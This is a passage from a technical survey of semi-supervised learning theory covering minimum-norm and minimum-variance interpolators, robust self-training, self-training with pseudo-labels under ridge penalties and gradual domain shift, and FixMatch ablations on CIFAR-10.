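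The learner needs an assumption about S or extra inputs. Oravkin and Rebeschini used the graphical lasso, which assumes that most pairs of coordinates are unrelated once the other coordinates are known. In their examples it worked almost as well as knowing S. Without such an assumption, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow in proportion to the number of weights. In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) proved that with N unlabelled inputs and d weights, the bias and variance differ from their intended values by at most a constant times √(d/N), so halving this bound takes four times as many inputs.

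### The same trade-off between optimisers

Amari and colleagues obtained the two interpolators by changing the optimiser. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix P before each step. Starting from zero weights, it converges to the exact fit with the smallest w′P⁻¹w. Ordinary gradient descent has P = I, so it finds the minimum-norm interpolator. Natural gradient descent sets P to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions change when its weights change. For linear regression the Fisher matrix is S, up to scale, so natural gradient descent finds the minimum-variance interpolator.

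Amari and colleagues proved that, with d weights and n examples, noise adds at least σ²/(d/n − 1) to the error for every preconditioner they considered, and that P = S⁻¹ attains this minimum. Oravkin and Rebeschini later showed that no exact fit has lower variance. The P that minimises bias is the covariance of the true weights, which the learner rarely knows. If the true weights are roughly equal in size in all directions, this P gives ordinary gradient descent. Errors from nonlinearity in the true function behave much like label noise, so they favour natural gradient descent.

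Minimising variance can greatly increase bias. Whitening, which rescales the inputs so that every direction has variance 1, turns the minimum-variance interpolator into a minimum-norm one. For Gaussian inputs, it then captures a fraction n/d of the signal on average, whatever S was. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, with 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the error from noise would fall from 0.018σ² to 0.010σ². But the fit would miss 99% of the signal's variance instead of less than 1%, because it would no longer favour the strong directions.

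*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) cites a similar objection from Wadia and colleagues, who argued that whitening can remove information needed for generalisation. It also cites cases in which whitening word or sentence embeddings improved results.

Oravkin and Rebeschini showed that either interpolator can be arbitrarily worse than the other. In their example there are twice as many weights as examples, and half of the directions have much more variance than the rest. Direct calculation gives these excess errors when the noise variance is 1 and the squared length of the true weight vector averages 1:

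| Variances of strong and weak directions | Minimum norm | Minimum variance | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.0001 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 and 1 | 100 | 2,501 | 5,000 |

The inputs in the bottom row are 100 times larger, so the signal is much stronger relative to the noise. In the top row, knowing S prevents a very large error, but the resulting model is still worse than one that ignores its input.

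Amari and colleagues tested the comparison on two-layer networks with 80 hidden units. They trained the networks on 1,024 images, using another network's outputs plus Gaussian noise as labels, until the training error was below 0.2% of its starting value. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100,000 unlabelled images, some possibly augmented. As they increased the noise, test error rose faster with ordinary gradient descent than with natural gradient descent. When they used fewer unlabelled images, the results of natural gradient descent moved towards those of ordinary gradient descent, as the linear theory predicts.

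These results do not carry over directly to Adam. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) explains that Adam builds its preconditioner from small-batch gradients, whose noise depends on the batch size.

### Mixing the two interpolators

*Mixed Semi-Supervised Generalized-Linear-Regression with applications to Deep-Learning and Interpolators* (Yuval and Rosset, 2024) combines the two fits. Its mixed interpolator is (1 − α) times the minimum-norm weights plus α times the minimum-variance weights. Both sets of weights fit every label, so the mixture does too.

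They treat the true weights as random and unrelated to one another, each with mean zero and variance τ². Let V be the reduction in error from moving to the minimum-variance interpolator, per unit of noise variance, and let B be the increase in error per unit of τ². The best mixing weight is

α = σ²V/(σ²V + τ²B)

This lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless the two interpolators are the same, and Yuval and Rosset proved that when they differ, the mixture has a lower expected error than either one alone. The unlabelled inputs determine V and B. To estimate σ² and τ² from the labels, Yuval and Rosset start with a guess for τ², calculate the noise variance it implies, attribute the remaining label variance to the signal, and repeat. A few rounds are usually enough.

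For the single training input (1, 0.1), V is 0.480 and B is 0.485. The table shows the expected excess error when τ² = 1. It also includes the best ridge fit, which needs no unlabelled inputs.

| σ² | Best α | Minimum norm | Minimum variance | Best mixture | Best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.118 | 0.555 | 0.114 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.82 | 5.51 | 5.46 | 0.92 |

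Mixing helps most when the two interpolators are about equally good. The ridge fit is better at every noise level, and far better when the label is mostly noise.

Oravkin and Rebeschini's main result explains the difference. They derived the best exact fit among all those whose weights depend linearly on the labels. When the true weights have equal variances, it is

ridge weights + S⁻¹X′(XS⁻¹X′)⁻¹ × (labels − ridge predictions)

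Oravkin and Rebeschini's fit takes the best ridge fit and closes the remaining gap at each training example with a minimum-variance correction. Natural gradient descent reaches it if training starts from the ridge weights instead of zero. The ridge fit is already the best linear method in this model, so the correction can only add error. At σ² = 1, it adds 0.25 to the ridge fit's error of 0.51. The total equals the best mixture's error because there is only one training example. With more examples, Oravkin and Rebeschini's fit is at least as good as the mixture. Their fit resembles Haas and colleagues' smooth function with narrow spikes.

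Yuval and Rosset's simulations confirm the advantage over the minimum-norm interpolator, but in at least one simulation, none of the exact fits they considered predicts well. It has twice as many weights as examples, very little variance in a fifth of the directions, and equal signal and noise variances. The limiting excess error, in units of the noise variance, is 2.04 for the minimum-norm interpolator, 1.50 for the minimum-variance one and 1.48 for the best mixture. Always predicting zero gives 1, and the best ridge fit gives about 0.74.

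With fewer weights than examples, there is only one least-squares solution, so S cannot help choose between solutions. *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023) describes extra inputs as typically ineffective at reducing variance when the linear model is correct. Yuval and Rosset proved that moving slightly from the least-squares solution towards an estimator that uses S still lowers the expected error. With half as many weights as examples and equal signal and noise variances, the best mixture of the two removes a quarter of the excess error in the limit by fitting the labels less closely.

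### Film ratings and photographs

Yuval and Rosset also predicted how Netflix users rated the film *Miss Congeniality* from their ratings of 40 other films, using small labelled subsets of the 12,931 users. With 15 times as many random features as labelled examples, the mixed interpolator had a lower test error than either interpolator alone. They did not compare it with a ridge fit on the same features, so the experiment does not show whether exact fitting was a good choice.

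For fully connected networks, Yuval and Rosset averaged the predictions of two trained models. One was an ordinary network that nearly fitted the labels. The other started from the first and kept the labels approximately fitted while reducing the spread of its predictions on unlabelled users. This average had the lowest error of the models compared. However, they had to stop training the second network before its predictions varied too little, because a flexible network could overfit the unlabelled data and predict badly. A sufficiently flexible function can satisfy the objective by being almost constant except at the labelled points, which is very similar to how the graph methods failed.

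Their largest experiment used a network that did not fit its training data exactly. The network predicted the horizontal position of the nose in photographs from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity faces. After ordinary training, they ran ten more passes with a mixed loss. One term of the squared loss is the average squared prediction, and the mixed loss estimates part of this term from the unlabelled images instead of the labelled ones. With 20,000 labelled images, the mean squared error fell from 2.46 to as low as 1.71. An earlier study had reached 1.68 with 160,000 labelled images. The unlabelled set included the test images without their labels, so the gain on new photographs might be smaller.

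In *A semi-supervised learning using over-parameterized regression*, Hagiwara (2024) instead uses unlabelled inputs to build the model, which is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each labelled or unlabelled input. The model therefore has more weights than labels. Hagiwara either adds a ridge penalty or removes some components of the fit, such as those with small singular values, rather than using the plain minimum-norm fit, which tends to predict worse than ridge regression. The unlabelled centres clearly helped on some datasets but not on others.

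### Extra correct examples that raise the error

An unsuitable norm can reduce accuracy even when every label is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, since the altered copies act as extra examples.

In their simplest example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the one training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The minimum-norm interpolator is (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, changes the interpolator to (0.5, 0.5, 1), because splitting the label equally between the first two weights gives the smallest norm. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the variances of these coordinates are 1 and 10, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

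Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if all directions have equal variance, because the norm that training minimises then matches the one that determines the error. It also stops once the training inputs span the whole space. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as they used more labelled images, which is consistent with limited data causing the loss.

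To reduce this loss, robust self-training first trains a standard model and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for unlabelled inputs. It then trains a robust model on the labelled and pseudo-labelled inputs together. Ordinary self-training, by contrast, does not train the model to withstand altered inputs. In the linear version that Raghunathan and colleagues analysed, the final weights w minimise

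(w − v)′S(w − v)

where v contains the standard model's weights. The weights w must also fit the labelled examples exactly and give the same prediction for an input and all its permitted alterations. The expression is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on unlabelled inputs.

The proof that this works is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. If the labels contain no noise and the alterations never change the correct answer, the true weights satisfy all the constraints. The final weights are the closest point to v that satisfies them, with distance measured by S, so

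error of v = squared distance from v to w + error of w

The final model's error therefore cannot exceed the standard model's. Its predictions do not change when inputs are altered, so its error is the same on altered and unaltered inputs. In the example with three weights, fitting the extra input while minimising this distance gives the weights (0.91, 0.09, 1). Their error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard fit and 2.75 for the minimum-norm fit to both examples.

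The argument fails with noisy labels, because the true weights no longer fit the labelled examples exactly. It also requires enough unlabelled inputs to determine S.

Raghunathan and colleagues then tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. TRADES is another adversarial training method.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
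|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training improved accuracy on both unaltered and adversarially altered images over the matching supervised method. But adversarial training still lowered accuracy on unaltered images, whereas in the linear theorem this drop disappears. The drop was 7.9 points without unlabelled images and 4.6 points with them when compared with standard self-training. Robust consistency training, which requires stable predictions on unlabelled images but does not fit pseudo-labels, did not improve accuracy on unaltered images, so the pseudo-labels seem to matter.

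Adversarial training had not lowered accuracy for rotations and small shifts. Robust self-training still raised accuracy on unaltered images from 95.0% to 95.8%, and accuracy under attack from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### Whether using S counts as regularisation

The minimum-variance interpolator is the limit of a penalised fit with penalty λw′Sw as λ shrinks to zero, just as the minimum-norm interpolator is the limit of ridge regression. Using S is therefore a form of regularisation, even when S enters through a preconditioner and the loss contains no penalty. It constrains predictions on unlabelled inputs but still fits the labelled examples exactly. The mixing weight α also needs tuning to the noise level, much like the strength of a ridge penalty.

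Choosing an exact fit with the help of unlabelled inputs is a poor substitute for a penalty that lets the model depart from noisy labels. When the true weights are unrelated to S and have equal variances, the formula for the best ridge fit does not contain S. Unlabelled inputs then help mainly by limiting the damage from fitting the noise. Early stopping has a similar effect to a penalty. Amari and colleagues found cases in which natural gradient descent had lower error than ordinary gradient descent at an exact fit, but higher error when each was stopped at the point where its error was lowest.

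Robust self-training adds knowledge of which alterations to an input leave the answer unchanged, and applies it to unlabelled inputs. S does not contain this knowledge.

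## From 2020: Training on a model's own predicted labels

In ordinary self-training, unlike the robust version, a single model learns from its own pseudo-labels. These labels already match the model's current predictions, so training on them may change nothing, however many unlabelled inputs there are.

If a linear classifier gives an unlabelled input a score of 1, the pseudo-label is +1 and the logistic loss is about 0.31. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the score to 10 and cuts the loss to about 0.00005, but no prediction changes because every score keeps its sign. Oymak and Gulcu proved that scaling up the outputs drives the pseudo-label loss to zero for any model whose scores are almost never exactly zero, provided the loss approaches zero as scores grow. In a neural network, scaling up the last layer is enough.

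Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) reach the same conclusion in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* for linear classifiers whose weights have no size limit. At least one of the solutions that minimise the loss on the pseudo-labels always classifies every possible input as the old model did.

The loss therefore does not favour a better model over the old one, although training may still change the model. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss moves a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin separator. The separator for the pseudo-labels can differ from the old boundary. If the old boundary runs along the edge of a gap in the inputs, training moves it towards the middle of the gap. If unlabelled inputs fill the space around the boundary, it can hardly move.

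Training a model on its own soft pseudo-labels does not change it at all if training starts from its current weights. A soft pseudo-label is the model's probability for a class, such as 0.8, whereas a hard one is just the more likely class. With a soft label of 0.8, the usual loss for a new prediction q is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. Kumar and colleagues point out that the current model therefore already minimises this loss, on finite as well as infinite data. The gradient at the current weights is therefore zero.

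Self-training can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that a language model could collapse when it was rewarded for matching its own most frequent answers, but that training stayed stable when it was rewarded for matching those of a fixed earlier version, recorded in advance.

### What a ridge penalty changes

Oymak and Gulcu worked out the effect of regularisation exactly for a linear classifier trained with squared loss on infinitely many unlabelled inputs. Each input has the form

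x = yXμ + σg

where y is the true label, +1 or −1, μ is a direction of length 1 that separates the classes, and g is Gaussian noise in every direction. The number X sets how far the example lies from the midpoint between the classes. They took X to be the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so many examples of both classes lie close to the midpoint and there is no gap.

Without a regularisation penalty, retraining a model on its own predicted labels only rescales its weights, so every prediction stays the same. Discarding the least confident predicted labels does not help, whatever the threshold.

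The reason is that the inputs, without their labels, form a single Gaussian cloud that is longer along μ than in other directions. So multiplying each input by its pseudo-label and averaging gives a vector tilted from the old weights towards μ. Least squares then multiplies this vector by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which removes exactly that tilt.

A ridge penalty λ leaves some of the tilt in place. Apart from a common factor, it multiplies the old weight in a direction of variance v by v/(v + λ), so it shrinks the weights least along μ, where v is largest. Oymak and Gulcu measured the improvement by the cotangent of the angle between the classifier's weights and μ, which grows as the two line up. One round of self-training multiplies the cotangent by

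(1 + σ²)/σ² × (σ² + λ)/(1 + σ² + λ)

This factor exceeds 1 for any positive λ. The table shows the result of one round when σ² = 1 and the correlation between the starting weights and μ (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.50. The classification errors were calculated directly.

| Regularisation | Factor | Correlation with μ | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 35% |
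| λ = 1 | 4/3 | 0.61 | 33% |
| λ tending to infinity, or a single gradient step | 2 | 0.76 | 29% |

The best possible error is 25%. A single gradient step from zero is an extreme form of early stopping, and it gives weights that point in the same direction as those from an infinitely strong penalty. A very strong penalty also makes the weights tiny, but this doesn't affect a classifier that uses only the sign of the score.

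Each repetition of the process multiplies the cotangent by the same factor. With λ = 1, five rounds raise the correlation to about 0.93. Oymak and Gulcu compare this to power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most.

The penalty works in this model because it turns the classifier towards the direction of greatest variance, which is also the direction that separates the classes. If the inputs varied more in some unrelated direction, such as the brightness of a photograph, the penalty would turn the classifier towards that direction instead. Labelled examples could counteract this if they stayed in the training loss, but here they are used only to produce the starting model.

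### When the classes are far apart

Self-training can improve a model without a penalty if the gap between the classes is wide enough. Oymak and Gulcu proved this for the same kind of data, but with X bounded away from zero. When the noise is small enough compared with the gap, the cotangent after one round has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the square of (starting correlation × smallest X / σ).

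The simplest case has X = 1 for every example, which gives two round clouds centred at μ and −μ. Direct calculation with infinitely many unlabelled inputs and a starting correlation of 0.50 gives these correlations after one round:

| Noise σ | No penalty | Very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

When the clouds are far apart, even a poor classifier labels most points in each one correctly. The average of the inputs it labels +1 is then close to the true centre of that class, and retraining improves the classifier with or without a penalty. As the clouds begin to overlap, retraining without a penalty loses most of its benefit, while a strong penalty still helps a great deal.

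With a finite number of unlabelled inputs, chance variation in each batch can outweigh the improvement. For the two-cloud data, Oymak and Gulcu retrained by averaging the inputs multiplied by their pseudo-labels, which is equivalent to an infinitely strong ridge penalty. One of their cases has 400 coordinates, 20 labelled examples and σ = 0.75. According to their formula, the labelled examples alone give a correlation of about 0.29, and one round with 400 unlabelled inputs raises it to about 0.44. A batch of fewer than about 110 would make the classifier worse.

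In their simulations, as few as three rounds with fresh inputs could also clearly beat 20 rounds on a single batch. When a model trains on the same inputs again, it can end up predicting the same labels every round, even though some are wrong. Strong regularisation did not prevent this.

### Data that shift gradually

Kumar and colleagues studied a model that has to adapt because its labelled examples come from one period or setting and the inputs then shift gradually. The model labels each new batch of inputs and trains on those labels before moving on to the next batch.

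Regularisation also helps a self-trained model cope with data that shifts between batches. If the weight vector of a linear classifier has length at most R, training pushes examples to a distance of at least 1/R from the boundary. When the next batch has shifted by less than that distance, the old model still labels most of it correctly, and retraining restores the distance. An unregularised classifier can reach a low loss with examples very close to the boundary, and the next shift may carry them across it.

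Kumar and colleagues proved that one round of self-training multiplies the loss by at most 2/(1 − ρR), where ρ is the largest distance any example moves, plus terms for finite data and for the best loss achievable on the new batch. When ρ is half of 1/R, this factor is 4, so the bound becomes useless after a few rounds unless the starting model is very accurate. They also constructed a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially. Without any shift, the loss can grow at most in proportion to the number of rounds, but self-training can still double the starting loss.

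They tested the method on three datasets:

- The first was artificial, with two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions whose centres and covariances changed over ten batches. The classifier was logistic regression with a ridge penalty.
- The second used MNIST digits at increasing rotations. The labelled images had rotations of up to 5 degrees, and the target images had rotations of 55 to 60 degrees.
- The third, called Portraits, used photographs of American high-school seniors, which the model had to classify by gender. The labelled photographs dated from 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973.

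For the two image datasets, the researchers used small three-layer convolutional networks, with dropout and batch normalisation as regularisation. To isolate the effect of regularisation on self-training, they started every run with the same kind of unregularised model, then either switched regularisation on or left it off. These are the accuracies on the target data, in per cent.

| Data | Hard labels, regularised | Hard labels, unregularised | Soft labels, regularised |
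|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 99.3 | 84.6 | 90.5 |
| Rotating MNIST | 83.8 | 45.8 | 44.1 |
| Portraits | 82.6 | 76.5 | 80.1 |

In supervised learning, regularisation usually matters less as the training set grows. Kumar and colleagues tested whether this holds for self-training by rotating the same set of digits in steps of 3 degrees, up to 60 degrees.

| Images | Regularised | Unregularised | Difference |
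|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 93.1 | 55.7 | 37.4 |
| 5,000 | 91.7 | 53.6 | 38.1 |
| 20,000 | 87.4 | 55.1 | 32.3 |

With ten times as many images, the difference in accuracy between the regularised and unregularised networks barely shrank, and only because the regularised networks became less accurate. The unregularised networks did not improve, as expected from the standstill argument, which holds even for infinitely many inputs.

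These results are good evidence that the implicit regularisation of ordinary training is not enough for this task. It may still have had some effect, since the unregularised networks did better than models that never adapted. In the test with 20,000 digits, for example, the unadapted model was 33.9% accurate.

It is harder to tell which part of the regularisation mattered, because the experiment removed dropout and batch normalisation together, and batch normalisation changes how a network trains as well as how closely it fits. The Gaussian test isolates the effect of regularisation better, because its classifier had an explicit ridge penalty, but it used a linear model. The networks were also small by current standards. Most importantly, a model that does not change loses accuracy with every batch when the data shift, but only fails to improve when they do not.

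### Few large updates or many small ones

Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, found that whether hard or soft labels work better depends on the number of rounds, so the low accuracy with soft labels does not settle the choice in favour of hard ones.

He analysed linear classifiers on two Gaussian clouds, with a new batch of unlabelled inputs and a ridge penalty in every round. He searched for the penalty and confidence threshold that gave the lowest error after the final round. With few rounds, the best strategy was to make large updates and use only confident pseudo-labels, which are close to hard labels. With many rounds, soft labels and a small penalty worked better, and the best penalty shrank as the number of rounds grew. When the two classes were equally common, the final classifier was almost as accurate as logistic regression trained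 on all the same inputs with their true labels.

This is consistent with soft labels leaving the model unchanged when there is no penalty. Takahashi also notes that the old model minimises the loss without a penalty, and he assumes a positive penalty for that reason. The penalty causes the model to change, and soft labels keep each change small.

Small steps reduce the noise that builds up as the weights move a given distance. To leading order, a small penalty λ moves the weights towards the true direction by an amount proportional to λ, while chance variation in the batch adds noise with variance proportional to λ². With a penalty ten times smaller, the model needs ten times as many rounds to travel the same distance, but each round adds a hundredth of the noise variance, so the total noise variance falls to about a tenth. Hard labels do not allow such small steps, because fitting them on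 a finite batch changes the weights noticeably even when λ is close to zero.

For squared loss, soft labels and equally common classes, Takahashi derived a formula for M, the squared correlation with the true direction. In the limit of small penalties, each round multiplies 1/M − 1 by exp(−λ/τ), with

τ = ½ Δ(Δ + 1)(a − 1)

where Δ is the noise variance and a is the number of unlabelled inputs per weight in each batch. With Δ = 0.5625, a = 2 and λ = 0.01 in his scaling, raising the correlation from 0.50 to 0.95 takes about 145 rounds. Each round uses a new batch, so the process consumes 290 unlabelled inputs for every weight. Part of the benefit of many rounds therefore comes from seeing far more data.

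Hard labels suited the experiments by Kumar and colleagues because the target kept shifting and the model had to change a lot in each round. The two sets of results are compatible, although one concerns small networks and the other linear models.

Many small updates cause a problem when one class is more common than the other. The ridge penalty shrinks the weights in every round but not the intercept, the constant that the classifier adds to each score. Eventually the intercept dominates, and the classifier puts almost every input into the same class, even though its weights point in the right direction. Takahashi combined two remedies, keeping the intercept from the original supervised model and starting with soft labels that were gradually made harder. With both, self-training came close to supervised accuracy even when the smaller class made up only 20% of the data.

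The calculations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they agreed well with simulations. Using fresh data in every round is a bigger limitation in practice, because most projects have one fixed collection of unlabelled inputs.

### Labels between hard and soft

Related papers study what a model should train on when every example has a label but some labels are wrong. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) shows that replacing the given labels with the model's own hard predictions can increase accuracy, and that the gain is largest when nearly half of the given labels are wrong. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) reports that the most useful soft labels are more extreme than the model's own probabilities but less extreme than hard labels.

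In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025), Javanmard, Das and colleagues derived the best way to combine a prediction with a noisy given label for certain linear classifiers. The best target is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the true label is +1, given both the prediction and the noisy label. Suppose the classes are equally common, 20% of labels are wrong, and an example is labelled +1. The label alone gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of +1. If the model's score gives odds of 3 to 1 against +1, the combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour and the target is about 0.14. If the score instead gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour, the combined odds are 12 to 1 and the target is about 0.85. An example on which the label and the model disagree therefore has little influence on the retrained classifier.

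Retraining on these graded targets still changes the model, for two reasons. First, the given labels supply evidence from outside the model. Second, the update averages the inputs weighted by their targets, with a correction for reusing the same data, rather than fully minimising a loss. In tests on features from pretrained networks, a practical version of the method outperformed earlier retraining schemes when label noise was high.

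### Overparameterised models retrained from scratch

Takahashi's formula for small penalties applies only when each batch has more inputs than the model has weights. With fewer inputs than weights, many models fit the pseudo-labels exactly. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed this case for linear regression without a penalty in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*. The first model is the minimum-norm interpolator of noisy labels. In each later round, the current model pseudo-labels a fresh batch of inputs, and the next model is the minimum-norm interpolator of those pseudo-labels.

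If a batch has at least as many inputs as there are weights, the old weights are the only ones that fit the predictions exactly, so retraining leaves the model unchanged. If there are more weights than inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator keeps only the part of the old weight vector that lies in the span of the new inputs, so retraining changes the model even though the old one fits its own predictions perfectly.

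This depends on starting each round from zero weights. If gradient descent started from the old weights, the loss and its gradient would already be zero, so the weights would not change. The regularisation is implicit and comes from retraining from scratch.

Each round of self-training shrinks the weights much as a ridge penalty does. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, a round keeps about v/(v + τ) of the old weight. If nearly all directions have variance 1, τ is the number of weights divided by the number of inputs, minus 1. Weights in high-variance directions therefore last for many rounds, while the rest shrink quickly. If the signal lies in the high-variance directions, self-training first removes mostly noise and later begins to remove the signal.

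The table applies the theorem of Wu and colleagues to an example with twice as many weights as inputs in every batch, so τ = 1. One strong direction has variance 25 and all the others have variance 1. The signal has variance 5 and lies entirely in the strong direction. The label noise has variance 1.

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise and sampling | Total excess error |
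|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

After very many rounds, the weights shrink towards zero and the error approaches 5, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. The number of rounds therefore needs tuning, like the strength of a penalty. Wu and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation that estimates the best number of rounds from the original noisy examples.

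Four rounds of self-training cut the error by more than three quarters, but a well-chosen ridge penalty on the original labels does slightly better, with an excess error of about 0.19 according to standard large-sample formulas. Self-training does better than ridge regression when the strong direction stands out more. If that direction's variance is 250 and the signal's variance stays at 5, the lowest error is about 0.010 for self-training and 0.023 for ridge regression. Wu and colleagues found the same reversal in their calculations. The comparison favours self-training somewhat, because it receives a new batch of unlabelled inputs in every round and ridge regression receives none.

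Self-training has no such advantage when the inputs vary equally in all directions, because signal and noise then fade at the same rate. The theorem implies that the error either rises in every round or falls in every round towards the error of always predicting zero. In the second case, always predicting zero would give a lower error than any round of self-training.

Wu and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first network on 10,000 images after corrupting 40% of the labels. In each of four further rounds, they trained a new network from scratch on fresh images, using the previous network's predictions as labels. Error on correctly labelled test images fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the error was still falling after four rounds.

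The rise and fall match the linear theory, but the experiment does not test whether implicit regularisation alone produced them. The description of the set-up does not specify weight decay, augmentation or training length. The experiment also does not compare self-training with stopping the first network early. Early stopping greatly reduced the harm from wrong labels in the experiments by Mallinar and colleagues.

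Proofs for nonlinear networks remain narrower. Takahashi describes a 2022 result by Zhang, Wang and others that unlabelled data reduce the number of labelled examples needed for networks with one hidden layer. The result assumes that the labels contain no noise, that a network of the same kind generated them, and that the starting model already meets certain conditions.

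## From 2020: Regularisation in semi-supervised image classifiers

The linear theory of self-training deals with ridge penalties and early stopping. Image classifiers instead rely mainly on a form of consistency regularisation, which trains the network to give a heavily distorted image the same answer it gave a nearly unaltered copy. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined this with pseudo-labels and became the usual point of comparison for later work.

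### How FixMatch works

Each training step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.

1. The network predicts the class of a weakly altered copy of each labelled image. A weak alteration flips the image left to right half of the time and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction.
2. The network also predicts class probabilities for a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing at this step.
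3. A strong alteration distorts another copy of the same unlabelled image. It applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotation, shearing or a change of colour, and then blanks out a patch.
4. The network predicts the class of the distorted copy, and the loss compares this prediction with the pseudo-label.

The loss has two terms:

total loss = average of −log p(true label, weak copy) over labelled images + λ × average of −log p(pseudo-label, strong copy) over unlabelled images

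Here p is the probability the network gives to that label for that copy, and λ is 1. Images below the threshold add zero to the second sum but still count in its average, so the second term starts small and grows as the network becomes more confident. Training also uses weight decay of 0.0005, or 0.001 for the larger network used on CIFAR-100.

The strong alteration avoids the standstill, in which scaling up the scores reduces the loss without changing any prediction. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.96 on the weak copy, but classifies the distorted copy as a fox and gives "cat" only 0.30. The loss is then 1.2, and scaling up the scores tends to increase it. The network has to change its answer for the distorted copy, which favours features of cats that survive the distortion. Those features can also help it classify images on which it was not yet confident.

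The loss still has bad solutions. A network can make the second term zero by confidently putting every unlabelled image in one class, and a flexible network could do this while fitting the labelled images as isolated exceptions, much like the spikes in the graph methods. Sohn and colleagues include the labelled images among the unlabelled ones, which forces each exception to cover that image's distorted copies too. This widens the exceptions but does not rule them out, so avoiding such a solution still depends on weight decay and implicit regularisation.

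### Which regulariser matters most

The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-10. Both columns use the same network and the same kind of strong augmentation, so the difference between them comes from the unlabelled images and how FixMatch uses them.

| Labels | Labelled images only | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.0 | 13.8 |
| 250 | 39.1 | 5.1 |
| 4,000 | 12.7 | 4.3 |

Ordinary pseudo-labelling, which trains on the same copy that it labels, had an error of 49.8% with 250 labels. Sohn and colleagues then changed one part of FixMatch at a time, using a single set of 250 labels on which the full method had an error of 4.84%.

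| Change | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak alteration in place of strong | Consistency | Accuracy peaked at 45%, then fell to 12% |
| Strong alteration when assigning labels | Quality of the targets | Training diverged early |
| No alteration when assigning labels | Quality of the targets | The network overfitted its pseudo-labels |
| No blanked-out patch | Consistency | 6.15% error |
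| Threshold of 0.25 | Selection of labels | 6.40% error |
| Weight decay ten times too large or too small | Weight penalty | Can cost ten points or more |
| Momentum of 0.99 instead of 0.9 | Optimiser | 21.97% error |

Without strong alterations, the network's final accuracy was close to the 10% expected from random guessing, so self-training destroyed most of what it had learned from the labels. The type of alteration also matters. Blending pairs of images instead gave an average error of 11.0%, and tiny changes chosen to disturb the prediction as much as possible gave 32.3%. FixMatch's success therefore depends on knowing which large changes leave the class of a photograph the same.

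The effect of weight decay is much larger than in the 2016 experiments with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, where switching it on or off changed accuracy by less than two points. However, Sohn and colleagues varied weight decay within FixMatch, so their result does not separate the effect of pseudo-labels from that of having few true labels. The network also uses batch normalisation, which cancels the overall scale of the weights in the layer before it, so weight decay in those layers acts largely by changing the effective step size. Changing the optimiser's settings could reduce accuracy just as much, as happened in the run with higher momentum. There is good evidence that FixMatch needs a suitable amount of weight decay, but weaker evidence that it needs weight decay to prevent overfitting.

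Constraining the class proportions also helps. Adjusting the pseudo-labels towards the proportions in the labelled set cut the error on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 50.0% to 40.1%. The 2003 graph method needed a similar correction.

### Gains over a well-tuned baseline

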